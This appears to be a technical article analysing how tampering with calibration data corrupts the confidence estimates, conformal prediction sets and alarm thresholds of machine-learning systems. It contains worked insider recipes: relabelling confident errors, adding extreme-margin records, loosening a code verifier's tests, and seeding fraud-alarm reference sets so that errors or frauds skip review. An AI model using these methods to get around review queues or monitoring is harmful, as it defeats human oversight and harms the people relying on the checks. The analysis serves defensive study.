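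Statisticians know this asymmetry from logistic regression, which fits a yes-or-no outcome by the same log-loss. Temperature scaling is logistic regression with one slope and no offset. Chi and Scott (2011), in *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*, use the term "implosion" because outliers shrink the slopes of a standard logistic regression towards zero, whereas in other models they often make estimates explode. In their one-variable example, adding five and then ten outliers visibly flattens the fitted curve. They also cite a 2002 result by Croux and colleagues that with $p$ input variables, $2p$ well-placed outliers can push the slopes as close to zero as one likes. In temperature scaling, a slope near zero corresponds to a very high temperature. *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models*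 (2016) plots the harmless side of the asymmetry, where a record's influence on the standard estimate vanishes as its inputs become extreme in the direction that agrees with its label.

An attacker who can only submit new records can easily make the system underconfident but can hardly make it overconfident. To make it overconfident, the attacker needs to edit or remove errors already in the calibration set.

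Removing a few errors can also have a large effect. If a set contains ten genuine errors with margin 40, deleting them raises the fitted confidence by as much as adding them lowered it, from 80% to 90% in the toy case. Relabelling an error changes the sum by exactly its margin. An insider therefore gets the most from each edit by starting with the largest-margin errors. These are also the most important errors to keep, because they are direct evidence that the model can be confident and wrong.

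A margin of 40 is extreme, since it means a raw confidence within $10^{-17}$ of certainty. The insider has to find a case where the model's confidence is that high and mislabel it, or enter the scores by hand if the pipeline stores them in a file. Some pipelines would weaken the attack by accident. Berta and colleagues, who fit every method on predicted probabilities, note that very confident ones can round to exactly 0 or 1. In single precision, a confidence rounds to 1 once the margin exceeds about 17. If the software then replaces the 1 with the nearest value below it, ten such records lower the toy confidence to about 86% instead of 80%.

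With more than two answers, the first-order condition compares the logit of the labelled answer with the average logit under the adjusted probabilities. A wrong label can then make a positive contribution if the labelled answer is a close runner-up. The maximum contribution from a correct record is still finite but rises with the number of answers, to about $2.6\,T$ for 100 and $4.4\,T$ for 1,000. The contribution from a confident error still has no limit.

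#### The effect on other cases

Cases with other margins move as well:

| Margin of a deployed case | Clean fit | After relabelling 80 errors | After adding 10 records with margin 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 87.5% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 90.0% | 98.0% | 80.0% |
| 8 | 98.8% | 99.96% | 94.1% |

Suppose a system sends every case with a fitted probability below 85% to a reviewer. The relabelling makes cases with margin 2 skip review, and the ten added records send cases with margin 4 to review, although the model's accuracy on both groups is unchanged.

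#### What random label errors do

Penso's thesis, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, contains the closest measurements. Penso randomly changed 20% of the validation labels for several medical image classifiers and then fitted a temperature as usual. One classifier, a ResNet-50, sorts skin lesions into seven diagnoses with 91% accuracy. Its calibration error, using bins with equal numbers of cases, was 3.5% before calibration and 2.0% after calibration on clean labels. After calibration on the noisy labels, it was 18.8%, more than five times the uncalibrated error.

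The size of the error is predictable. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of labels change to a random other class out of $k$, true accuracy $A$ appears as

$$\tilde{A} \approx (1-\epsilon)A + \frac{\epsilon}{k-1}(1-A).$$

The lesion classifier's apparent accuracy works out to 73%, which is 18 points too low. This gap is close to the measured error. In Penso's tests, the fitted temperature rose roughly in a straight line as the share of wrong labels increased to 40%. When the network's training labels were also noisy, 10% noise was enough for calibration to raise the lesion classifier's error from 3.0% to 8.1%.

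These results confirm that wrong calibration labels can do more harm than skipping calibration, but they cover only the underconfident direction, and only noise levels that an insider would find hard to hide. They also don't show the effect of large margins, because Penso appears to have chosen temperatures by minimising the binned calibration error rather than the log-loss. Under that criterion, a wrong label changes its bin's accuracy by the same amount whatever its margin.

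An insider may not need false labels to change the fitted confidence, because whoever decides how to merge annotators' votes can shift it while every vote remains genuine. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) used datasets where several people had labelled each item, and compared temperatures fitted to only the winning label with temperatures fitted to the full split of votes. In all nine configurations, the winning-label fit did worse against the full split, by 0.002 to 0.134 in Brier score, the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes.

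### Platt scaling

Platt scaling works on a signed score $z$, positive when the model favours "yes", and reports the probability of "yes" as $q = \sigma(az+b)$. Shahini, Bartel and Pohl (2025), in *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction*, write temperature scaling as the special case $a = 1/T$, $b = 0$. The developer minimises the same log-loss, now over two numbers, and gets two conditions:

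$$\sum_i (y_i - q_i) = 0, \qquad \sum_i z_i\,(y_i - q_i) = 0,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a "yes" label. The first makes the average reported probability equal the share of "yes" labels in the calibration set. The offset is useful when scores lean to one side. Shahini and colleagues tested models that predict which code changes will introduce defects, on data where only 8% to 13% of changes do. Platt scaling clearly improved the two worst-calibrated models, while the results of temperature scaling varied.

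The offset also lets the insider change confidence differently for the two answers. Suppose the toy set contains 500 "yes" predictions with score 4 and 500 "no" predictions with score −4, and 90% of each group is correct. The clean fit has $a = 0.55$ and $b = 0$. The insider then changes the labels on 40 of the 50 wrong "yes" predictions to "yes". Because $a$ and $b$ together can match both groups exactly, the system now reports 98% for "yes" and still 90% for "no". Under temperature scaling, the same 40 edits would raise both to 94%.

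This attack can also change answers. The new fit has $a = 0.76$ and $b = 0.85$, so $q$ now exceeds one half for any score above −1.1. If the system takes its answer from the calibrated probability, cases with scores between −1.1 and 0 switch from "no" to "yes". Temperature scaling never changes the answers, but Platt scaling preserves them only if the offset is zero or the system decides from the raw scores. Shahini and colleagues write that neither method alters a model's accuracy, which is guaranteed to hold for Platt scaling only under those conditions.

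Confident errors affect the fit nearly as much as before, and the offset does little to limit them. Adding ten "no" labels at a score of 40 lowers the reported confidence to 79% for "yes" predictions and to 81% for "no" predictions, although all ten records are on the "yes" side. Software that fits the curve to probabilities instead of logits, as the common scikit-learn package does, avoids such extreme inputs because no probability exceeds 1, but it tends to calibrate less well. In tests by Berta and colleagues on ordinary tabular models, fitting to probabilities made predictions worse, while Platt scaling on logits was among the three best two-class methods overall.

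For language models, the labels in a Platt fit often come from software. Hao and colleagues average the logits of the tokens in an answer and fit $a$ and $b$ to labels from a verifier. For programming tasks, the verifier runs the generated code and records pass or fail. An insider who loosens a test in the verifier changes the label of every wrong answer that now passes from fail to pass, without opening the calibration file.

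### Histogram binning

In histogram binning, a bin's value is the share of its records in which the model's answer is labelled right. Guo and colleagues show that this share minimises the squared error within the bin. If a bin has $n$ records, changing one label moves its value by $1/n$, and no other bin changes if the boundaries are fixed.

All 1,000 toy records have the same score and fall into one bin, so relabelling 80 errors as correct or deleting 82 errors again gives 98%. The ten records with margin 40 have much less effect here, because each record counts once however large its margin. If they fall into the same bin, the value drops from 90% to 900/1,010, or 89.1%. If the developer has set up a separate bin for extreme scores, the value for the original records stays at 90%.

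Real calibration sets have records in many bins, so an insider can choose which one to tamper with. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 records are in the top bin, with 4 errors, and the other 800 have 96 errors. The clean value for the top bin is 98%. If the insider relabels those 4 errors as correct, the system reports 100%. Overall accuracy on the set rises only from 90.0% to 90.4%, less than half the ordinary sampling error for a set this size. But the stated chance of error in the top bin falls from one in 50 to zero, so software that multiplies that chance by the loss from a mistake will calculate an expected loss of zero, which gives no reason to check.

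Lowering the top band also takes few records relative to the size of the set. Relabelling 16 correct records as wrong brings the band to 90%, and adding 45 wrong records brings it to 80%.

An insider can also exploit details of the software. In the version that Berta and colleagues use, an empty bin takes the rate for the whole set. If a low-confidence bin has five records, three of them right, its value is 60%. An insider who deletes all five raises that value to about 90% if that is the average of the remaining records. Another variant sets the boundaries so that every bin holds about the same number of records. Adding or deleting records then shifts the boundaries too, which spreads some of the damage to neighbouring bins.

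### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function $f$ that minimises $\sum_i (y_i - f(s_i))^2$, where $s_i$ is the score and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The usual algorithm sorts the records from lowest to highest score and starts with each record as its own block. If a block has a higher average $y_i$ than the next, the algorithm merges the two and gives them their pooled average. It repeats this until the averages never decrease.

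This procedure uses only the order of the scores, so a wrong record with margin 40 has the same effect as one placed just above the highest genuine score. In the toy case, the ten extreme records start as a block with value 0 above a block at 90%. The algorithm merges the two blocks into one at 89.1%.

If the 200 records in the top-band example form one block at 98% and the other 800 form another at 88%, relabelling the four errors raises the top block to 100% and leaves the lower one unchanged, as with histogram binning. Lowering the top block is harder because the fitted function cannot decrease. Up to 22 wrong records added at the top affect only that block. The 23rd brings its average below 88%, so it merges with the 800 records beneath it, and the insider then has to lower the average of the whole set. Reaching 80% takes 125 added records, compared with 45 for histogram binning.

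Where few records have high scores, a single one can change the fitted probability substantially. If the top block consists of ten correct records, the system reports 100% for that block, and one added error lowers this to 91%, provided the block below is no higher. A variant called Venn-Abers calibration calculates this sensitivity. As Berta and colleagues describe it, the method adds each new case to the calibration set twice, once with each label, and refits each time. The two results are 91% and 100% for the block of ten, and 97.5% and 98.0% for the block of 200 with four errors. The gap between the results shows how far one additional record at that score could move the estimate. It does not measure the effect of adding several records or deleting one.

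### Spread damage and aimed damage

| Method | Fitted numbers, two answers | Toy case after adding 10 wrong records with margin 40 | Cases affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 80% | All |
| Platt scaling | 2 | 79% for "yes", 81% for "no" | All, though the insider can favour one answer |
| Histogram binning | 1 per bin | 89.1%, or 90% if they fall in another bin | Those in the same bin |
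| Isotonic regression | Depends on the data | 89.1% | Those with nearby scores |

When a calibration method fits only a few numbers, an edit to any record affects confidence at every score, whereas a method that fits many lets an insider change one range of scores and leave the rest as it was. If, in the set with 200 records in the top band, those records have a margin of 7.1 and the other 800 have a margin of 3.6, a temperature of 1.82 fits both groups. Under temperature scaling, relabelling the four errors in the top band as correct raises that band's confidence only from 98.0% to 98.3%, less than the rise from 88.0% to 88.8% in the other cases. Under either of the binned methods, the same four edits raise the top band to 100% and change nothing else. An insider who wants a particular kind of error to go through unchecked would therefore prefer the binned methods, while one who wants to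 flood the reviewers would prefer temperature or Platt scaling, where a few confident errors have a large effect.

When a model has more than two classes, an insider can target one of them. Developers usually extend histogram binning and isotonic regression by fitting a separate map for each class against all the others, then rescaling the results to add up to one. The 25,000 ImageNet images that Guo and colleagues held out contain about 25 from each of 1,000 classes, so relabelling five images from one class removes about a fifth of its positive examples. The rescaling spreads some of the change to other classes. The tampering can also change which class gets the highest probability, and Guo and colleagues found that binned methods tend to change predictions even on clean data.

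In Berta and colleagues' results, the three methods with the best average record on two-class problems were all logistic curves fitted to log-probabilities, with two or three parameters each. Histogram binning often made predictions worse than leaving them uncalibrated. These results suggest that developers who choose by measured performance will tend to pick logistic methods. Aimed attacks on these methods are difficult, but a handful of confident errors can lower every estimate, so this weakness is likely to be the more common one in practice.

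## How tampering changes thresholds and prediction sets

A conformal threshold depends only on the order of the calibration scores, so one extreme record can't move it far, although a few such records can badly distort a fitted temperature. The damage to the threshold depends on how many records the insider alters and on which side of the threshold they started. Most of this damage can be calculated from the threshold rule without an experiment.

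### Setting the threshold

Split conformal prediction, the usual version of the method, divides the labelled data into one part for training and another for calibration. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the procedure for any model:

1. Train the model on the first part and choose a nonconformity score $s(x,y)$, a number that is larger the worse answer $y$ fits case $x$ according to the model. A common choice for a classifier is one minus the probability it gives to $y$. For a numerical prediction it is the distance between $y$ and the predicted value.
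2. Compute the score $S_i$ of each of the $n$ calibration records, using the recorded label.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold $\hat q$ is the score in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case $x$, output every answer that scores no higher than the threshold, $C(x) = \{y : s(x,y) \le \hat q\}$.

With 1,000 records and a miscoverage level of 10%, $k$ is 900.9 rounded up, so the threshold is the 901st smallest score. If that score is 0.90, the set includes every answer the model gives a probability of at least 0.10. A case with probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 gets a set of two answers.

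When $\alpha$ is smaller than $1/(n+1)$, position $k$ lies beyond the last score, so the threshold is infinite and every set contains every answer. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) reports this outcome for 82 problems from HumanEval, a programming benchmark, at $\alpha$ = 1%, because 82 records cannot support an error rate below 1/83, or 1.2%. An error rate of 1% needs at least 99 records, so an insider could make the sets useless in the same way by deleting any two records from a set of 100.

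### Why average coverage holds

If the $n$ calibration records and the new case are exchangeable, and the model scores them all by the same rule, then their $n+1$ scores are exchangeable too. If no two scores are equal, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$.

The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when the true answer's score is no higher than $\hat q$. This happens when fewer than $k$ calibration scores lie below it, which means that its rank among all $n+1$ scores is at most $k$. Therefore

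$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\bigr) = \mathbb{P}(\text{rank} \le k) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

With 1,000 records, coverage is 901/1,001, or 90.01%. Ties can only raise this figure. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$ (*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, 2021).

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. A particular sample of 1,000 records may give a threshold slightly too high or too low. Across such samples, coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of just under one percentage point, which gives a scale for judging the effects of tampering.

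### Poisoned training data and poisoned calibration data

The proof doesn't depend on how good the model is. A classifier that assigned probabilities at random would still have 90% coverage, because its sets would contain about 90% of all possible answers. This is why Li and colleagues' poisoned training images harmed their targets but hardly changed average coverage. Zargarbashi and colleagues conclude that an attacker who wants to break the coverage guarantee has to alter the calibration set. The calibration scores then no longer come from the same process as the new score, so the new score's rank is no longer uniform.

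Average coverage can also fail if someone leaks the calibration set to whoever trains the model. The guarantee, as stated in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), requires a holdout set that played no part in training. Suppose a trainer gets the model to memorise the 100 calibration records with the highest scores, so that those scores fall almost to zero while all others stay the same. The threshold drops to what was the 801st smallest score, and coverage falls to 80%.

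In a milder version without memorising, the trainer builds several equally good models and keeps the one with the smallest threshold on the calibration set. Its low threshold is probably partly luck, so its coverage will tend to fall short. If chance affected 20 candidates independently, the lowest coverage among them would be about two percentage points below the target. An engineer who wanted small prediction sets could do the same thing in good faith.

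Someone with read-only access to the calibration set can also do harm after calibration. *Black-Box Reliability Certification* excludes from its threat model an adversary who looks at the calibration set and then chooses which queries to submit, because exchangeability then fails by design.

### Moving the threshold by rank

Suppose an insider takes the 50 largest of the 1,000 scores and lowers them to nearly zero. The 901 smallest scores now consist of those 50 and the 851 that were originally smallest. The threshold therefore falls to the original 851st smallest score, and coverage is 851/1,001, or 85.0%. Users still expect a 10% miss rate, but the actual rate is about 15%. The drop in coverage is more than five times the standard deviation from ordinary sampling.

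Zargarbashi and colleagues measure damage in the same way, by finding where the poisoned threshold would rank among the clean scores. The same count gives the effect of other edits:

| Change to the 1,000 records | Original rank of the new threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 901 | 90.0% |
| Lower the 50 largest scores | 851 | 85.0% |
| Delete the 50 largest scores | 856 | 85.5% |
| Add 50 records with very low scores | 896 | 89.5% |
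| Raise 50 scores from below the threshold to the top | 951 | 95.0% |
| Add 50 records with very high scores | 946 | 94.5% |
| Delete the 50 smallest scores | 906 | 90.5% |

Changing any 50 of the 149 records with scores above the new threshold would work equally well, so the insider can pick those whose changes are easiest to explain.

Lowering a score usually means changing the record to match the model's prediction. For a classifier, the insider finds an example the model got wrong and replaces the correct label with the model's answer. This works if the model was confident enough in that answer for the new score to fall below the threshold. For a numerical prediction, the insider overwrites the recorded outcome with the predicted one, and the score becomes zero. Raising a score is simpler, because the insider can use any label the model considers very unlikely or add a digit to a recorded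 amount. Changing the inputs also works. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* shows that stronger adversarial perturbations of the calibration inputs lead to higher coverage.

Raising has a breaking point. If the insider raises 99 scores from below the threshold, it becomes the largest genuine score that remains. With 100 raised scores, only 900 genuine ones are left, so the 901st smallest is one that the insider entered and can be as high as the insider likes. For a numerical prediction, the interval can be arbitrarily wide. Where the score is one minus a probability, it cannot exceed 1, but a threshold of 1 already admits every possible answer. In general, the number of raised scores that breaks the method is

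$$b = \lfloor \alpha\,(n+1) \rfloor,$$

where these brackets mean rounding down.

Lowering the threshold can leave some sets with one answer and others with none. If it falls from 0.90 to 0.45, the case with a top probability of 0.84 keeps one answer, but a case with a top probability of 0.50 gets an empty set. Scholten and Günnemann mention both empty and overly large sets as known results of poisoning.

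If developers fit a separate threshold for each type of case, changing only a few records can corrupt the threshold for a small group. In a group with 20 calibration records and a 10% miscoverage level, the threshold is the 19th smallest score. Sharply lowering the two largest scores reduces the group's coverage from 90.5% to 81.0%, and sharply raising any two makes its prediction sets too large to be useful. In a group of ten, raising one score is enough to make the sets too large.

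### Choosing which records to alter

Suppose a software fault, rather than an insider, overwrites the scores of 50 random records with very low values. About 45 of them were already below the threshold, so lowering them has no effect. The 950 untouched records are still a random sample of genuine cases. The threshold is the 851st smallest score among them, and coverage is 851/951, or 89.5%. Coverage therefore falls by half a percentage point, compared with five points when an insider gives the same number of records the same scores.

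Statisticians call random replacement Huber contamination, after Peter Huber, who introduced the model in 1964. Each record independently has a probability $\delta$ of coming from some other distribution. The attacker can choose any distribution for these records but can't choose which genuine records they replace.

Choosing which records to alter matters most to an insider who wants overconfidence. Lowering a random record's score affects the threshold only if the score was above it. This is true of about 10% of records when $\alpha$ is 10%, so choosing the records multiplies the effect roughly tenfold. When $\alpha$ is 1%, it multiplies the effect about a hundredfold. Choosing hardly matters for raising scores, because with $\alpha$ at 10%, about 90% of records are already below the threshold. Giving 50 random records very high scores produces coverage of 94.7%, compared with 95.0% when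 the insider chooses them.

An attacker who can only add records does about as well as chance. Adding fifty records with low scores reduces coverage only to 89.5%. As with temperature scaling, an attacker who wants an overconfident system gains most from being able to edit or remove the records on which the model does badly.

### The worst case for interval length

Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length Under Huber Contamination*, work out how far random contamination can change the length of a prediction interval. Their intervals extend a distance $q$ either side of the predicted value, so the length is $2q$. Let $F(t)$ be the share of clean scores at or below $t$. If a fraction $\delta$ of the calibration distribution is bad, the share of all scores at or below $t$ is at least $(1-\delta)F(t)$ and at most $(1-\delta)F(t)+\delta$. With unlimited data, the threshold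 therefore lies between

$$q_- = F^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1-\alpha-\delta}{1-\delta}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad q_+ = F^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\delta}\right).$$

If $q$ is the clean threshold, the largest possible change in length is

$$2\max\{q_+ - q,\; q - q_-\} \;\text{ for } \delta < \alpha, \qquad \text{and infinite for } \delta \ge \alpha.$$

The result assumes that clean scores have no upper limit and that $\alpha$ is below one half. Both extremes can be reached by giving every bad record the same score. A score of zero gives the narrowest interval, and any score above $q_+$ gives the widest. At $\delta = \alpha$, the threshold no longer has a finite upper bound. This is the breaking point of 100 records in 1,000.

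An insider who chooses which records to tamper with can move the threshold further. The two fractions in the formulas become $1-\alpha-\delta$ and $1-\alpha+\delta$. The table gives the resulting interval lengths for normally distributed model errors and $\alpha$ = 10%, in multiples of the errors' standard deviation. Without tampering, the length is 3.29.

| Share of records altered | Narrowest, random records | Narrowest, chosen records | Widest, random records | Widest, chosen records |
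|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.28 | 3.20 | 3.38 | 3.39 |
| 5% | 3.24 | 2.88 | 3.88 | 3.92 |
| 9% | 3.20 | 2.62 | 5.09 | 5.15 |
| 10% | 3.19 | 2.56 | unlimited | unlimited |

The interval narrows gradually and by a bounded amount for both kinds of attacker. To halve it, an insider would have to lower about 31% of the scores. The interval widens faster near the breaking point because clean scores become sparse in the upper tail, so each further step in rank covers a greater distance.

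Zhang and colleagues also derive a bound for finite samples. As the calibration set grows, the sampling error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the set's size, but the error from contamination doesn't shrink. Collecting ten times as many records makes the threshold steadier but doesn't change the shift if the same share of records is bad.

Their experiments fit the theory. In the synthetic one, the outcome was a simple function of five random inputs plus normal noise, with 5,000 records each for training and calibration and 10,000 for testing. The researchers replaced a growing share of records with copies of one impossible record, which had an outcome of −80 when genuine outcomes lay within a few units of zero. Contaminating only the training data changed the interval length steadily, while contaminating only the calibration data changed it much more sharply as the bad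 share approached 10%. Beyond that point the intervals were very wide but still finite, because the bad record's score was finite. An insider who exceeds that share can therefore control the interval width by choosing the bad record's score.

The tests on real data used less extreme contamination. One of the four datasets was Abalone, a standard set of shellfish measurements, with 1,670 calibration records. The researchers shifted outcomes by a constant, increased their noise, gave the noise heavy tails, or moved the inputs and added uneven noise. Interval length generally moved further from its clean value as the share and severity of the contamination rose, and several settings showed a sharp increase near 10%. Most results stayed below the curve for a reference attack that gave every bad record a score of 200. Ordinary corruption is therefore milder than the worst case, although it can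 have the same breaking point.

Random contamination also makes the number of bad records uncertain. At a nominal rate of 10%, one run replaced between 144 and 183 of the Abalone records, depending on the type of contamination. The breaking point is 167. An insider can count the edits and choose whether to stay below the breaking point or go past it.

To test the narrowing of prediction intervals, Zhang and colleagues replaced the outcomes of random calibration records with the model's own predictions, as an insider would. The intervals narrowed and coverage on clean test data fell, unless the researchers calibrated at a suitably corrected miscoverage level.

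### Alarm thresholds

A fraud detector that flags unusual transactions can set its alarm with the same rule. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, describe such a system. Its calibration set consists of normal transactions, and the score $s$ is higher for more unusual ones. For a new transaction the system computes a conformal p-value,

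$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(X_i) \ge s(X_{n+1})\}}{n+1},$$

which is small if few normal transactions look at least as strange. It flags the transaction if $\hat p$ is at most $\alpha$, which is then the target rate of false alarms.

With 1,000 normal records and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the system flags a transaction if at most nine records score at least as high, so the threshold is the tenth-largest score. By raising ten scores above the rest, an insider can make the threshold as high as desired. Lowering the ten largest scores can reduce the threshold only to the original twentieth-largest score, which raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2%.

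If tampering raises the threshold far enough, every prediction set contains every possible answer, which is hard to overlook. The same edit stops an alarm system from flagging anything, which could be mistaken for a month without incidents. Disabling the alarm takes fewer altered records when the target false-alarm rate is lower. With 1,000 calibration records, it takes 100 at a target of 10%, ten at 1% and one at 0.1%.

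An insider planning a fraud could tamper with the reference set without inventing any data, by adding ten past frauds of the same kind as normal transactions. The threshold would then be at least as high as the lowest of their ten scores, so the system would let through any new fraud that scored no higher than that lowest score.

Unnoticed frauds also get into reference sets by accident, with the same kind of effect. Five high-scoring frauds among the 1,000 records would halve the false-alarm rate to about 0.5%, and the system would also miss more real frauds. Bashari and colleagues prove that contamination makes the detector raise too few alarms whenever the bad records tend to score higher than the normal ones, and they observed this on nine datasets. They regard an inflated false-alarm rate as possible under attack but less common in practice. This is more reassuring about the cost of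 investigating honest customers than about missed fraud, because accidental contamination usually has the effect a fraudster would want.

Careless cleaning causes the opposite error. An analyst who removes the highest-scoring records as suspicious will also remove some genuine but unusual transactions, which makes the threshold too low. On one dataset, Bashari and colleagues found that this kind of trimming raised the false alarm rate above the intended limit. An insider could trim the data the same way to overwhelm investigators with false alarms, and present it as routine data cleaning.

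### When honest noise only makes sets larger

Random label errors tend to enlarge prediction sets, as Penso notes, because the model usually gives a random wrong label a low probability, which raises the threshold. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, tested this on 10,000 small images, each labelled by about 50 people. They calibrated on 2,000 of the images using one person's label for each, which differed from the majority vote in about 5% of cases. The resulting prediction sets contained the majority label for about 93% of the other images, compared with 90% after calibration on the majority labels.

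The rank calculation gives a result of this size. If 5% of labels are wrong at random and all of them get very high scores, coverage rises to 94.7%. Einbinder and colleagues measured coverage of about 94% in a synthetic test with 5% of labels replaced uniformly at random. Real mistakes raise coverage less, because people tend to confuse categories that the model also scores similarly. Einbinder and colleagues found a similar result for numerical outcomes, using a model that predicts photographs' attractiveness ratings. They calibrated it on average ratings from 10 people and treated the average from about 200 as the true value. The intervals were too wide and covered more than 90% of the true values.

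Some researchers argue that users can generally feel safe calibrating on noisy labels. However, the noise makes the prediction sets larger, and *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) describes this extra caution as often excessive.

Einbinder and colleagues prove that label noise does not lower coverage under certain conditions on the noise and the model. In one case, labels flip uniformly at random and the classifier ranks the classes in the right order. In another, the errors in a numerical outcome are symmetric. In each case, the noise spreads the scores out and raises the threshold. They also prove that this result does not hold in general, because for any kind of label noise there is a scoring rule under which the noise lowers coverage.

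In some of their experiments, noise lowered coverage without a contrived scoring rule. One experiment changed labels from the rarest class to the most common one, as when an annotator of medical images marks a rare abnormality as normal. The model had learned from data with the same mistakes, so it probably gave the wrong labels high probabilities and therefore low scores. In another, a "contractive" error moved each numerical outcome towards the average by a random fraction of up to one half, which made the intervals too narrow. Errors that were always positive also reduced coverage, but not when the model had learned from clean data.

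Clarkson and colleagues (2024) take a more general approach in *Split conformal prediction under data contamination*. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the paper bounds the change in the expected threshold by a product of three factors: the share of bad records, a constant that depends on the sample size and the threshold's rank, and the distance between the clean and bad score distributions. This distance is roughly how far the scores would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The bound is informative when bad records score much like good ones, as many honest mistakes do. An attacker who can enter arbitrarily high scores can make the distance, and therefore the bound, arbitrarily large. The constant also grows with the square root of the sample size, so a larger calibration set makes the bound looser.

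Einbinder and colleagues consider adversarial noise unlikely in practice unless there is a malicious attacker. But an insider doesn't need unusual noise, because the ordinary kinds that lower coverage are easy to imitate. For example, marking rare abnormalities as normal looks like a common oversight. A cleaning rule that caps extreme outcomes changes only those records, and if they are the ones the model predicted worst, the rule lowers the largest scores in the set. Capping 50 such records in 1,000 could lower coverage by the full five percentage points.

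## What corrupted confidence does in a deployed system

A wrong confidence estimate does harm only when a person or a program uses it to decide something, such as whether to check an answer before acting on it. The argument for calibration poisoning having a high impact is that a few altered records can change a very large number of these decisions, all in the same direction, without making the model's answers worse.

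### A review queue

Suppose a company's model handles 10,000 cases a day in one confidence band and gets 90% of them right. A program releases answers with a reported confidence of 95% or more and sends the rest to reviewers. With clean calibration, the system reports 90%, so reviewers see all 10,000 cases. If an insider relabels 80 of 1,000 calibration records, as in the earlier toy fit, the system reports 98% and the program releases everything. About 1,000 wrong answers a day then go out unreviewed, while users who rely on the 98% figure expect 200.

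*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for when review is worth its cost, which allows an estimate of the loss. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right, an error costs $L$, a review costs $c$, and a share $r_H$ of cases are still wrong after review, then review is cheaper exactly when

$$q < 1 - r_H - \frac{c}{L}.$$

If an error costs \$100, a review costs \$4 and 1% of cases are still wrong after review, reviewing a case costs \$5 on average. Releasing it without review therefore costs less only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. Releasing a case that is 90% likely to be right costs \$10 on average, but at a stated confidence of 98% it appears to cost only \$2. If the system released 10,000 such cases a day instead of sending them to review, the company would calculate a saving of \$30,000 a day, while its expected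 losses would rise by \$50,000 a day.

The harm begins abruptly, when reported confidence reaches the review threshold. Relabelling 49 records raises it to 94.9% and changes no decision, but relabelling a 50th raises it to 95%, and all 10,000 cases skip review. Confidence varies more in real caseloads. Under temperature scaling, relabelling 80 records lets every case whose correct confidence lies between about 84% and 95% skip review. Cases above that range already skipped it, and cases below it still go to reviewers, so the damage depends on how many cases fall within the range. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which analyses how to set review thresholds, assumes calibrated probabilities and expects the general shape of its results to hold under mild miscalibration. That expectation does not cover a shift large enough to move a whole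 range of cases across the threshold.

### Four premises

The argument for high impact rests on four premises, and there is a serious objection to each.

#### One small dataset governs every later prediction

*Resolve, Clear, or Defer* (2026) tests a method for sorting candidate detections in ecological data that sets its confidence threshold for automatic decisions using only 100 labelled examples. The method picks the setting that automates the most decisions while keeping the error rate on automatically decided examples to at most 5%. If the model is wrong on ten of the 100, an insider who relabels five of those to match the model's answers lowers the apparent error rate for the whole set to 5%. The method can then automate every decision, at a true error rate of 10%.

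A set this small can also go wrong without an insider. A model with a true error rate of 10% makes five or fewer mistakes on about one in 17 random samples of 100 records, so chance sometimes leads to the same threshold. This is a good reason to distrust very small calibration sets, but an insider can still corrupt larger ones. With 1,000 records, a model that is 90% accurate has almost no chance of appearing 95% accurate by luck, while an insider who relabels 50 errors produces that result every time. Luck also makes a model look worse about as often as it makes it look better.

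#### The model's accuracy does not change, so routine tests pass

Fitting a temperature leaves a model's accuracy unchanged, as Guo and colleagues note. Lee and colleagues write that deployed systems typically monitor only accuracy or loss, because checking calibration requires representative labelled data, which is rarely available after deployment.

However, the accuracy of the system's output depends on human review as well as on the model. In this band, 99% of cases are right after review, but only 90% are right when the program releases them unreviewed. A company that learns the true outcome of each released case would see that drop within days. The drop can therefore go unnoticed only where outcomes arrive late, never arrive, or exist only for reviewed cases. The last condition is natural in a review queue, since the reviewers produce the labels. A calibration test would also reveal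 the gap if the insider could not alter the test's labelled cases.

#### People and software act on the number

Software often acts on confidence estimates without human review. *When to Trust the Map* (2026) describes a system that maps known software vulnerabilities to entries in an automotive threat catalogue and sorts each match by calibrated probability. The system accepts matches above an upper threshold automatically, sends those in the middle to an analyst, and holds the rest for more evidence. In the most conservative mode, automatic matches enter a vulnerability registry without further review. The evaluation set the thresholds and calibration parameters on development data and applied them unchanged to new cases, so an error in those parameters would affect every match.

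In an experiment reported in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants who worked with an overconfident AI had a misuse rate (reliance on wrong advice) of 41%, compared with 28% for those who saw well-calibrated confidence. Only 26% of the first group recognised that the AI was overconfident.

People can learn to correct for misleading confidence estimates, though. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI's answers were right using only its stated confidence. Over 50 trials, accuracy rose from 55% to 87% among people shown overconfident estimates and from 62% to 88% among those shown underconfident ones. The overconfidence group accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers early on and 19% by the end. Learning was much harder when higher confidence meant lower accuracy, and 44% of that group failed to adapt.

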